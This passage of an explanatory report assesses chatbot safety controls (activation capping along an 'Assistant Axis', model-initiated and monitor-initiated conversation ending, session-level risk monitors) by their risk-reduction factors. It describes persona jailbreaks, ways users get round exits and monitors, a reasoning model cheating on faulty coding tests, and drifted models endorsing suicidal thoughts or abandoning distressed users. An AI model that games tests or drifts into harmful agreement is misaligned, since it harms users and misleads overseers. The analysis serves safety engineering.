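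Researchers call such a mixture a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the projection, a score for how far the activation points in that direction. For an activation of only two numbers, (2, 7), and a direction of (1, 0), the projection is 2 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

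### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues obtained the Assistant Axis by subtracting one average from another. They used 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. They also used 240 questions meant to reveal character, including one about how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They paired every prompt with every question, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged which replies stayed fully in role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in those replies.

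They then collected 1,200 default replies to the same questions, in which the model answered as itself with either no system prompt or a neutral one. The axis is the mean default activation minus the mean role-playing activation, computed separately at each layer. For example, if the default mean were (6, 3) and the role-playing mean were (2, 3), the difference would be (4, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one.

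The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of replies, including tone. Lu and colleagues also pushed two base models (models that have not yet had chat training) toward the assistant end of the axis. When these models completed sentences about their purpose, they wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often about religion. So the axis measures how much the model resembles a helpful professional, which is related to harmlessness but not the same. A harmful reply in a businesslike voice could score higher than a harmless pirate story.

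Lu and colleagues also looked for the line along which the role averages differ most from one another. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. But capping along it reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis did, so the exact direction matters.

### The capping rule

Let v be the axis scaled to length one, h the activation, p the projection of h on v, and τ the floor. The rule is:

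- If p is below τ, replace h with h + (τ − p)v.
- Otherwise, leave h as it is.

Suppose that h is (2, 7), v is (1, 0) and the floor is 5. Then p = 2, so the rule adds (5 − 2)v = (3, 0), and the activation becomes (5, 7). Its projection is now 5, and the second number hasn't changed because v is zero there. An activation of (6, 7) would stay as it was because its projection is already above 5. Despite its name, then, the "cap" is a floor that limits only how far the model can move away from the assistant.

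Lu and colleagues applied the rule at every token. They had to apply it at several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, perhaps because later layers otherwise rebuild what the correction removed. They chose layers 46 to 53 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper sets the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 sampled replies, some from the default assistant and some in other roles. The percentiles must be counted from the assistant end, because the paper places the average default reply at about the 25th percentile and describes the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th. The floor is therefore high, close to where an ordinary assistant reply sits. Anyone who rebuilds the control from the paper and counts in the usual way, from the other end, would get a much weaker one, with three quarters of the replies above the floor.

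A high floor also means that the cap acts fairly often. If the floor is near the average, activations on a good share of ordinary English text must fall below it and be slightly corrected. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes capping as a light-touch measure that leaves most behaviour unchanged, and that may still be true of the model's behaviour.

The cap is easy to audit because a developer can log the projections at the capped layers, and any value below the floor means the software has failed. Like a turn limit, the cap applies no matter what the user writes. But it guarantees only the value of a projection, and a safety case also needs evidence of how many harmful replies the cap prevents.

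### Harmful answers with and without the cap

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 attack prompts covering 44 kinds of harm. Each prompt told the model to play a character who would be likely to go along with a harmful request. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates before and after:

| Model | Harmful answers without the cap | Harmful answers with the cap | Reduction | Risk reduction factor |
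|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% | 2.0 |

The paper reports a reduction of nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of the same work reports roughly 50%. A 60% reduction would cut harmful answers by a factor of 2.5, and a 50% reduction by a factor of 2. The absolute rates fit Anthropic's figure. If the reduction had been 60%, Qwen's rate would have fallen to about 33% and Llama's to about 26%. The higher figure may come from the search for good settings, since, according to a caption in the paper, the chosen setting was selected for reducing jailbreaks by 60%. A safety case should use the factor of 2, because the before-and-after rates support it.

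A single industrial protection usually reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. To match that, the cap would have had to cut Qwen's rate of harmful answers on the same prompts to about 8%, or 91 out of 1,100. Qwen still gave about 450 harmful answers with the cap. Without any attack, the uncapped models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the same kind of question, so a capped model under attack is still at least seven times as likely to give a harmful answer as an uncapped model not under attack.

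The cap seems to have done little harm to the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues ran four benchmarks, which test instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and scores held steady or rose slightly. Qwen's mathematics score, for example, rose from 81% to 83%. None of these benchmarks covers fiction or role-play, where a good reply may need activations well below the floor, so a company with a storytelling app would have to measure any loss of quality itself.

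Lu and colleagues also noticed that benchmark scores were 2–3% lower when they ran the models with vLLM, a faster program for serving models, than with the library they used for the main tests. They report this as a nuisance in comparing results, but for a safety case it's a reason to test the cap on the software that will serve real users.

### Weak points in the evidence

Lu and colleagues chose the cap's setting using the same results they report. They tried four floor levels and many ranges of layers, measured harmful answers and benchmark scores for each, and picked the best trade-off. The best result among many settings is usually partly luck. With 1,100 prompts the luck is probably small, because the standard error on a rate of 41% is about 1.5 percentage points. If the chosen setting was lucky by two standard errors, its true rate is 44%, and the factor falls from 2.0 to 1.9. Tuning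 the cap on only one family of attacks is a larger problem. Attacks that don't ask the model to play a character may not move it along the axis, so a cap tuned on persona prompts may do little against them. Tuning the cap on one family and testing it on another would show how well it works on attacks it wasn't tuned for.

The grader adds less uncertainty than one might expect. It agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, they would have made the capped and uncapped rates look closer than they are, and the true rates would differ by a factor of about 2.3.

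Attack prompts are also only a stand-in for the problem that most concerns a chat company, a model that drifts over a long conversation with someone who isn't attacking it. The evidence on that problem is a few case studies. They include the conversation, described earlier, about whether Qwen was conscious, one in which a user withdrew from everyone but Qwen, and one in which a distressed user grew attached to Llama and eventually expressed suicidal thoughts, which the model endorsed. In all three, the cap replaced harmful replies with much better ones. Qwen hedged about its own consciousness and pointed the isolated user toward other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

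In each case, however, Lu and colleagues tested the capped model by replaying messages that the user had written in response to the uncapped model. A real user who got a measured reply at turn 5 might have calmed down, in which case the replay makes the cap look worse than it is. The user might also have argued harder or left for another chatbot. The researchers found that the replayed messages didn't badly disrupt the conversations, but this shows only that the transcripts still read naturally.

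The three conversations are also in the paper because they went wrong, and since models reply differently each time, some might have gone better on a second run without any cap. Even if the three had been random draws, three clean trials could not support a failure probability below 0.63, or a factor above 1.6. Lu and colleagues could have run a better test by repeating their simulated therapy-like and philosophical conversations with the cap on, letting the simulated user react, and counting the harmful replies. If the cap cut the share of harmful conversations from 10% to 5%, about 430 conversations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

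The capping results are also limited to two open models, both dense, meaning that every token uses all of the weights. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode and tested no frontier models, reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Many commercial assistants are one or more of these.

Newer models also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift during long coding sessions in 23 frontier models from ten organisations and found both strong and weak drift among reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. By contrast, the smaller models that Lu and colleagues tested had stayed close to the assistant persona over 15 turns of coding work. *ContextEcho* scored the models' text and didn't measure their activations, so it can't show whether the drift follows anything like the Assistant Axis. A developer of a frontier model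 therefore can't assume that its model drifts in the same situations as the smaller models, or that the same kind of activation floor would stop the drift.

### Thirty-one languages

Lu and colleagues used English text to build the axis and set the floor. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, collected replies in each language, and subtracted the averages as before.

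The axes for the other 30 languages differed in direction from the English one, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and a mean of 0.743. Random variation between samples explains only a little of the difference, because two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had 0.886. Similarity tended to be higher for languages with more pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Chinese was an exception, with a large share of the archive but a similarity of only 0.62.

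A low similarity between the axes weakens the correction. If the cap raises an activation by 3 along the English axis and the similarity is 0.378, the activation rises by only about 1.1 along the Swahili axis.

The floor causes a separate problem in languages other than English. Yoo and colleagues measured where the model's default state, its ordinary behaviour with no role and no drift, lies relative to the English floor. It lay above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and was generally furthest below in the languages with the least text online. A cap with the English floor would therefore act constantly in those 30 languages, even when the model was behaving normally. It would push the model toward the English-speaking assistant, most strongly in the languages the model handles worst.

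A cap that pushes constantly in a low-resource language could help or harm users. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model starts out closer to role-playing in such languages, so a smaller nudge would take it out of character. That would be consistent with the higher success of attacks in these languages, and if it is right, the constant push might help. But a low score on the English axis may also come partly from the language itself, in which case the cap would partly be correcting for the use of Swahili, for example, rather than for role-playing. The benchmarks that showed no loss of ability don't settle this, because the cap rarely had to raise the model's score by much in English.

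Yoo and colleagues did not measure harmful answers under capping. They measured them under steering, which adds the same push to every token whether or not the token is below a floor. Across nine languages, a strong push toward the assistant reduced clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9%, a factor of 2.2. At that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. This makes it plausible that capping would also reduce harm outside English, but the cap's push depends on the floor, and the experiment doesn't show how large a push the cap would give or what it would do to ordinary answers. (The translations also came from a model, with no human check.)

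Developers of a multilingual product could set a separate floor for each language. They would then have to decide which floor applies when a user writes half in English and half in Tagalog. A user who worked out which language had the weakest floor could also switch to it.

### Later tests and variants

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested the released cap on copies of Qwen3-32B trained on synthetic documents about why people use chatbots. One copy, whose documents said that users mostly want to exploit others, saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests. It had also moved further from the assistant along the axis than the other copies, which was a reason to try capping. With the cap on at layers 46 to 53, the copies still held the beliefs from their documents, and the amounts they sent to other players in a trust game barely changed.

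A model can have the wrong position on the axis and behave badly without the position causing the behavior. The cap moved the projection back but the attitude remained, presumably because training had stored it elsewhere in the network. Kumar and colleagues tested beliefs and money games, not harmful advice. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data shouldn't expect the cap to undo what the model learned from it.

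*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) changed the method, using directions for honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. Its methods, like Lu and colleagues' cap, correct only tokens below a threshold, but they move those tokens past the threshold. If a token's projection p is 2 and the threshold is 5, the cap raises p to 5, while one of the paper's methods, at its standard strength, reflects p across the threshold to 8.

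Herbster and colleagues gave the models system prompts that told them to deceive or dismiss the user, and both selective methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion. They then tried conversations of five and ten turns in which a simulated user reacted to the corrected replies, which avoids the fixed-message problem. The effect lasted, and the selective methods caused much less repetition than pushing every token. But the replies were scored from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and we can't calculate from a rise in the average score what share of harmful replies the methods prevented.

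*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reductions, but on a different problem. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-27B, a reasoning model, on coding tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates cheating from declining to cheat, and capped activations along it. Without a cap, the model cheated in 27% of 60 runs. With the loosest cap it cheated in 10%, and with the two strictest it never did. The capped model solved 72–77% of the ordinary versions of the tasks, compared with 75% for the uncapped model.

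Zero failures in 60 independent runs would support a failure rate of at most 5%, a reduction by a factor of about 5. The evidence is weaker than that because the 60 runs were 30 tasks run twice. The result still shows that capping can work in a reasoning model over sessions of up to 120 turns, and that a direction made for one specific misbehaviour may do better than a general one for character.

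Meek and colleagues also put a floor under a direction linked to citing a set of rules against cheating. This worked less well, and cheating remained at 10–22%. A ceiling on one direction is the same as a floor on its opposite, so the difference must come from the directions they chose rather than from using a floor.

Their results also show that little of a cap's setting carries over to a new task. When they moved from coding to questions in ordinary language, the projections shifted and they had to choose new thresholds. The best cap, which needed a direction retrained for the new task, reduced cheating from 42% to 18%. With that cap, the share of garbled or otherwise useless answers doubled from 4% to 8%.

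Listing rules against cheating in the prompt worked about as well on the coding tasks as a strict activation cap. The rules left 2% cheating and required no access to activations. However, most of that benefit disappeared when the user added a sentence telling the model to disregard such rules. Meek and colleagues didn't test that sentence on the capped model, so they haven't shown that the cap would hold up better, although that is the main reason to prefer it.

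### Credit by model, language and harm

The evidence supports different credit for different uses:

| Use | Credit supported |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B with the tested settings, in English, against a single persona-based attack | About 2 |
| The same models in English, drifting in conversation with ordinary users | 1 until a test with reacting users, though the case studies suggest a real benefit |
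| The same models in other languages | 1 |
| Frontier, reasoning or mixture-of-experts models | 1 until the developer builds and tests an axis for that model |
| Harmful replies given in the assistant's normal character, or attitudes learned in training | 1 |
| Attackers who keep trying | Close to 1 |

The last row follows from the attack results. If 41% of attack prompts succeed against capped Qwen and attempts are independent, someone who tries five prompts has a 93% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Without the cap, the chance is almost 100%, so the cap reduces it by a factor of only about 1.08. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but people also learn from failed ones.

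Ordinary users are less of a problem for capping than for a turn limit. Capping doesn't end the conversation or erase its context, so they have no particular reason to restart. If they do, the cap works from the first turn of the new session.

The company in the medicine example could measure its own factor if it ran an open model on its own servers. (A company that rents a model through another firm's interface usually can't reach the activations.) The company would collect 100 logged conversations that ended in bad advice, stop each one just before the bad reply, and generate that reply again with and without the cap. It needs both versions because some bad replies won't recur even without the cap. Suppose 70 of the 100 are bad again without the cap and 35 with it. The factor is then 2. Comparing 35 with the original 100 would wrongly give 2.9.

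Much of the bad advice may come from a model that never left its usual character. An assistant can tell someone to stop taking a medicine in its usual calm, professional voice because it has the facts wrong. If 40 of the 100 daily failures are of that kind, the cap can reduce failures by a factor of at most 2.5, even if it prevents all the others. If it prevents half of the others, the factor is about 1.4. The company's claim requires a factor of 10, so at least 90 of the 100 failures would have to come from drift, and the cap would have to stop nearly all of them.

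## Ending a conversation

Conversation ending closes a session when something goes wrong in it, unlike a turn limit, which closes every session after the same number of turns. It therefore depends on detecting the problem. The model can do this itself if the developer gives it a way to end the session, or a separate system such as a classifier can do it.

### Bing's early chat endings

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), a study of models that can leave conversations, reports that Microsoft let both an automated classifier and the model itself end Bing chats. In 2023, users posted online what they presented as Bing's instructions for when the model should do so. One version told the model to "disengage gracefully" when it detected adversarial behaviour. Another told it to end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user".

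That second rule is very broad. A user who demands instructions for a bomb and a user who points out the same mistake for the third time are both in tension with the model. Users complained that Bing ended chats too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the endings mainly to avoid controversial replies. To count such a control in a safety case, a company would need to know what share of harmful conversations it ended in time and how many harmless ones it also ended. Forum complaints don't measure either.

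### How Claude ends a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The main purpose was to protect the model. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but it looks for easy ways to reduce possible harm to them. In tests before release, Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what the company calls apparent distress when users pressed for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic also sees some relevance to safeguards, but its post includes no estimate of how much harm to people the feature prevents.

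The feature works like this:

1. A user keeps making harmful requests or abusing Claude, and Claude refuses and tries to redirect the conversation.
2. If several attempts fail and a productive exchange looks hopeless, Claude may close the chat as a last resort. It may also close a chat when the user asks it to.
3. The user can't send new messages in that chat, but their other chats stay open.
4. The user can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message in the closed one and continue from there in a new branch.

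Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that came with the conversation-ending tool in July 2025, as Ensign and colleagues summarise them, were broader. They prohibited Claude from ending a chat that involved any potential self-harm, violent harm or mental health crisis, and required it to give an explicit warning before ending any other chat.

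Requests for information that would enable large-scale violence were among those Opus 4 most strongly tended to avoid, but a user who makes one may be about to hurt people, and Claude should stay in the conversation with such a user. Whether Claude can end the conversation therefore depends on how it interprets the user's intentions.

Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, from November 2026, says that the feature now works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as well as on Claude.ai. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* ties it to the Claude Opus models, but neither report lists the versions that have it. A company that builds its own app on Claude shouldn't assume that its assistant can end a conversation, and may have to build that feature itself.

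The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation in 2025, but Claude never did. One attempt is weak evidence of how often the exit works. But because Claude can choose whether to leave, a safety case can't treat this option as equivalent to a fixed 40-turn limit.

### The ban on abusing Claude

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its *Usage Policy* would prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" from 12 November. According to a company statement quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude*, the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on models remain acceptable. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic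 say about abusing Claude AI?* notes that Anthropic hasn't published a full definition of abuse.

Anthropic enforces its new rule against bullying Claude primarily by ending conversations. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning users. However, the wider policy lets Anthropic warn users, slow or limit their access, and suspend or close their accounts over any suspected violation. It also forbids using another account to get around a ban. A persistently cruel user could therefore lose their account, though Anthropic hasn't said at what point.

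The ban adds little to a safety case about harm to people, because it concerns how users treat the model. Many users who are in danger are polite, and plenty of rude users aren't in danger. Tom's Guide reports an analysis of more than 8 million messages from a panel of American chatbot users, a third of whom had sworn at or insulted a chatbot at least once in a year. The most common triggers were the chatbot failing to follow instructions (19% of the derogatory messages) and giving an incorrect answer (18%), so a user who swears at the assistant in the medicine app may be correcting a wrong dose.

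### How often models choose to leave

Ensign and colleagues measured how often models leave when they have the option. They offered the exit in three ways:

- **A tool.** The system prompt describes a function that the model can call to leave.
- **A string.** The system prompt tells the model that it can leave by writing a particular word.
- **A question.** After each reply, the software inserts a message asking whether the model wants to leave, then removes the question and the answer from the context.

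Researchers replayed real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and had three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4 32B) reply to every user message. The models chose to leave at some point in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

These figures are probably too high. The earlier replies in each transcript came from a different model, and tests showed that this could raise the exit rate by up to four times. Ensign and colleagues don't have a good explanation for the effect. The question method also produced mistakes. A model that had spent the conversation rephrasing sentences sometimes tried to rephrase the question, and about 22% of the Qwen exits they checked were due to this or a similar error. After correcting for both problems, they estimate real exit rates of 0.06% to 7%.

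They also built a benchmark of 1,630 single messages, most of them harmful requests, and tested many more models on it. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. If leaving were the only protection against those requests, a model that left 2.2% of the time would have a risk reduction factor of about 1.02. (Most of these models can also refuse, so staying in the conversation isn't by itself a failure.)

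No model actually ended a conversation in these tests. The offers described leaving as switching to a new conversation and said that this would not affect the current one. A model might behave differently if its decision really cut someone off. The exit rates also come from general conversations and benchmark prompts, whereas a safety case needs the share of dangerous conversations that the model would leave before doing harm. Even if the medicine assistant left 7% of dangerous conversations in time and no user came back, the factor would be only 1.08.

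### Exits without refusals

A model refuses when it doesn't do what the user wants, and exits when it stops taking part in the conversation. The two often coincide, as when a model refuses a request for malware and also leaves, but either can happen alone. Ensign and colleagues found an exit without a refusal in up to 13% of the replayed conversations.

Ensign and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. They sent a jailbreak to Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B, got a compliant reply, and placed this exchange before each benchmark message. Successful jailbreaks reduced refusals but tended to increase exits. Exits without a refusal rose from a baseline of 0–2% to as much as 34%.

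A plausible reason is that whoever wrote the jailbreaks aimed them at refusals and did not know about the exit. If so, the exit might still work after an attack has disabled the model's ordinary defences, which would make it useful as a second protection in a safety case. If a model no longer refused anything but left a third of harmful conversations in time, the number that succeeded would fall by a factor of 1.5.

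That factor would be hard to defend. It comes from two small models, and for the tool and the string, Ensign and colleagues had to approximate how often a model leaves when it would not have refused, because a model that leaves may write nothing else. They multiplied the exit rate for each message by its non-refusal rate in a separate run. This estimate is too high if a model mostly leaves when it would have refused anyway. An attacker who knows about the exit can also add a line telling the model never to use it.

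With the question method, the software asks the model whether it wants to leave only after the model has written its reply. Unless the product holds the reply back until the model answers, the user receives any harmful text before the chat closes.

### Whether a drifted model would leave

Conversation ending fails the independence test described earlier when a model has drifted, because the drifted model itself decides whether to leave. The jailbreak results suggest that this dependence isn't total, but they may not apply to persona drift, which can happen in a friendly conversation without the sudden and obvious attack of a jailbreak.

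A model may be least likely to end a conversation when the drift is friendly. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a user withdrew from everyone except Qwen. Nicholls and colleagues' simulated user spent 116 turns building a shared delusion with a chatbot that called itself Anima. Neither user was abusing the model or pushing past repeated refusals, so Claude's last-resort rule would not have applied. That rule assumes that the model has already noticed the problem and tried to redirect the user, but a drifted model that agrees with the user has no reason to redirect them.

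The tool and the string may also fail in long conversations, because both rely on an offer in the system prompt. Ensign and colleagues warn that models which handle long contexts poorly may forget that they can leave. They didn't measure how often this happens, and apart from the replayed conversations, their experiments used at most two or three user messages. The medicine assistant mostly fails after turn 40. Asking the model after every reply whether to end the conversation avoids this problem, but it takes considerably more computing and brings back the mistaken exits.

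The company could measure the dependence by taking logged conversations in which the assistant drifted and later gave bad advice, offering the model the exit from the first turn, and counting how often it left before the harmful reply. It should run the same test on long conversations that went well. If the model leaves both kinds equally often, the exit does no more than a random turn limit would.

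Even a well-timed exit prevents only later harm. When a single reply does the damage, as with advice to stop a medicine, leaving at the next turn is too late. It may also make things worse, because the user can no longer ask a follow-up question that might have revealed the error. Ensign and colleagues found similar cases with Qwen, in which a user correctly pointed out a mistake and the model recognised it, lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information, and ended the conversation. In the medicine app, the assistant should correct the dose and continue the conversation.

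### What it costs to come back

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try again in a new chat after Claude ends the first. Suppose Claude complies with a particular harmful request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 20 times in one chat has a 64% chance of success. If Claude ends the chat after the fifth attempt and the user leaves for good, the chance is 23%, a reduction by a factor of 2.8. If the user instead makes the other 15 attempts across three more chats, the chance is 64% again, so ending the chat doesn't reduce it.

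Editing an earlier message may help an attacker even more than opening a new chat, because the new branch keeps everything up to the edited message and drops what came later. A user who spent ten turns building a cover story before Claude began to refuse can go back to the tenth turn and keep the story without the refusals. Anthropic allows editing so that people don't lose important long-running conversations, which is a sensible aim for a feature it built for the model's welfare. For a safety case, however, this means that ending a conversation can undo some of the resistance the model had built up.

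Against determined users, ending a conversation should count for the time they need to get back to where they were. In the example, opening three new chats at ten seconds each takes the user half a minute. The method described earlier, which credits account bans in hours, would give Claude's exit almost no credit.

A timeout delays a user longer than ending the conversation does. Ensign and colleagues describe Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, in which the model can block a user from all conversations, either permanently or for a period it chooses. If the app blocked the user for a day after every five attempts, the same 20 attempts would take at least three days. The company could count that delay in its safety case after testing how quickly people get around the block, for example with a second account. It would also lock some people out by mistake, for a day instead of a few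 seconds.

### Scoring the whole session

Using an outside monitor avoids relying on a drifted model to judge itself. Many monitors check one message or reply at a time, so they miss harm that builds up over individually acceptable turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps a running risk score between 0 and 1 for the whole session. After each turn, the monitor updates measures of how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed about particular people or organisations, and whether the model is refusing less often. A small neural network combines these measures with a few other features to produce the score.

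They tested the monitor on synthetic eight-turn sessions, pairing each harmful session with a harmless one on the same topic. In a version with three kinds of attack, they set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful sessions, and the alarm also went off in 17.5% of the harmless ones. They report that, with five kinds of attack and a threshold chosen to keep false alarms on ordinary chats at or below 1%, the monitor caught every harmful session in the test set.

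For the same monitor and test set, Mishra and colleagues report 90% detection at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492. Raising a threshold can't increase the number of sessions that exceed it, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run. They also report that the same small increase reduced false alarms on ordinary chats from 100% to zero. If that is right, a slight shift in scores after a product update could make the monitor stop nearly every conversation.

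The monitor would also end many harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold just above the highest score in 1,000 ordinary chats, so none of those chats could trigger a false alarm. On average, about one new chat in 1,000 will exceed a threshold chosen this way. The medicine app has a million conversations a day, so the monitor would wrongly end about 1,000 of them daily, ten for every dangerous conversation it could catch. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly end 10,000. The true number could be higher, because the researchers had filtered out ordinary chats with unsafe keywords, and people who use a medicine app often mention drugs and overdoses.

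The monitor did much worse on attacks written by people. Mishra and colleagues trained it on synthetic sessions, kept a threshold that had caught 90% of synthetic attacks, and applied it to 750 human-written attacks of three turns each. One version caught only 20.7% of these and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless chats. If the app had ended every conversation in which the monitor caught an attack before any harm occurred, the failure probability would have been 0.793 and the factor about 1.3.

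The monitor still ranked most human-written attacks above harmless chats, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. Catching 90% would have meant flagging about 16% of the harmless chats. A company therefore needs to set the threshold using harmful conversations from its own users, not just synthetic ones.

The monitor also performed poorly on kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. When the researchers left out attacks that split a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces, it ranked harmless sessions as riskier than the attacks more often than not. It could also miss friendly drift. If a user and a chatbot discuss the same delusion for two hours, the conversation may stay on topic, disclose nothing sensitive and include no refusals, which would keep all three of the main measures low.

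The detection rates also count an alarm at any point in the session. On the first version of the benchmark, the alarm came on average with two to four of the eight turns left, depending on the version of the monitor. A safety case may count only alarms that come before the first harmful reply. To stop that reply, the app has to hold it back while the monitor calculates the score. The calculation took 73 milliseconds a turn in eight-turn sessions but 1.7 seconds in sessions of 128 turns, so the delay would be longest in the conversations that most need checking.

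Mishra and colleagues recommend ending a session only if the risk persists after milder steps. Their policy starts with a warning and a question about what the user intends, then adds obstacles such as confirmations, then switches to a stricter model or system prompt. This sequence makes false alarms less disruptive, because most people would see only a question. It also allows more time for harmful replies, and the safety case has to include those that come between the first alarm and the ending.

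### Ending a conversation with someone in distress

Closing a chat when the user mentions suicide leaves the user alone, even though it stops the model from saying anything harmful afterwards. Because of this danger, Anthropic tells Claude not to end conversations with users at imminent risk. Claude's ability to end conversations should therefore get no credit for reducing harms to these users. A risk-reduction factor above 1 would count a control that the developer has deliberately switched off in these cases.

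A model may also leave when it shouldn't. Ensign and colleagues found that models left conversations about mental health concerns and even writer's block, where Qwen gave its difficulty with such an emotional topic as the reason. These were small models without Claude's instructions, but the results still show that a developer who lets a model end conversations has to test whether it leaves vulnerable people.

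Suppose that each day 1,000 people tell an assistant they are thinking of suicide, and 20 of them would get a harmful reply. A monitor ends 15 of those 20 conversations in time, but also ends 98 of the 980 that would have gone well, so 113 people in distress are cut off. If being cut off does on average more than about 13% (15/113) as much harm as a harmful reply, the monitor makes things worse overall. Counting only harmful replies would still show a fourfold reduction, from 20 to five.

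Nobody has measured that percentage, and it probably varies widely between people. The company can avoid much of the problem by keeping the conversation open. When the monitor detects a risk of suicide, the app could switch to a model whose crisis behaviour has been tested, show local crisis contacts, or offer a person to talk to. Each option needs its own evidence, but the user still gets a reply.

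### Credit for each trigger

The table gives the credit that each trigger can earn, assuming that users can return immediately unless it says otherwise.

| Situation | The model decides | An outside monitor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that builds up with ordinary users | 1 until tests show that drifted models leave in time | 1 without tests on the company's own conversations, then the measured factor per person, up to the default ceiling of 10 |
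| A harmful reply with no earlier warning | 1 | 1 unless the app checks the reply before showing it |
| Users at risk of harming themselves | 1 if the model has to stay; below 1 if it leaves anyway | Possibly below 1 if the app closes the chat |
| Determined users | 1 | 1 |
| Determined users who face a timeout | The delay that tests support, in hours | The delay that tests support, in hours |

In the medicine example, most users are asking politely about their own treatment, so an exit for abusive conversations would almost never be used, and the company should give it a factor of 1. An outside monitor could help more. If it ended 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations in time, and a quarter of those users came back and got the same advice, 40 cases would remain, a factor of 2.5. The monitor could reach the factor of 10 that the company's claim needs if it caught 95 of the 100 and no more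 than five of those users came back and got the same advice. The company would also have to count any harm to people whose harmless conversations were ended, including those who had just asked what to do about a missed dose.

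## Combining controls without counting the same protection twice

A company that can't reach the factor it needs with one control will probably add another. In the medicine example, the turn limit has a factor of about 5.3 if one in ten of the harms it prevents happens anyway after a restart, and the outside monitor has a factor of 2.5. Multiplying them gives about 13, which is above the 10 the company's claim requires. But multiplying is valid only if the monitor does as well on conversations that get past the turn limit as on dangerous conversations in general, and it will probably do worse.

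### The chance that both controls fail

For two controls, A and B:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

Suppose controls A and B each fail on 10% of demands. If B is no more likely to fail when A has failed, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of demands, a joint factor of 100. If B fails in half of the cases where A fails, both fail on 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of demands, a joint factor of 20. At 100 demands a day, that means five harms a day instead of one. If B fails every time A does, B adds no protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

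Separate tests of A and B can't distinguish these cases. Thirty clean trials of each control support the claim that each fails with probability at most 0.1, but supporting a joint failure probability of at most 0.01 takes 299 clean trials with both controls running.

Nuclear engineers have used a scale for the cases in between since the 1980s. It comes from a method for estimating human error, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write its five levels as one formula. If B alone fails with probability k, it fails with probability a + (1 − a)k after A has failed, where a is the degree of dependence. For two controls that each fail 10% of the time, the levels give:

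| Dependence | a | B fails, given that A fails | Both fail | Joint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 69 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 44 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

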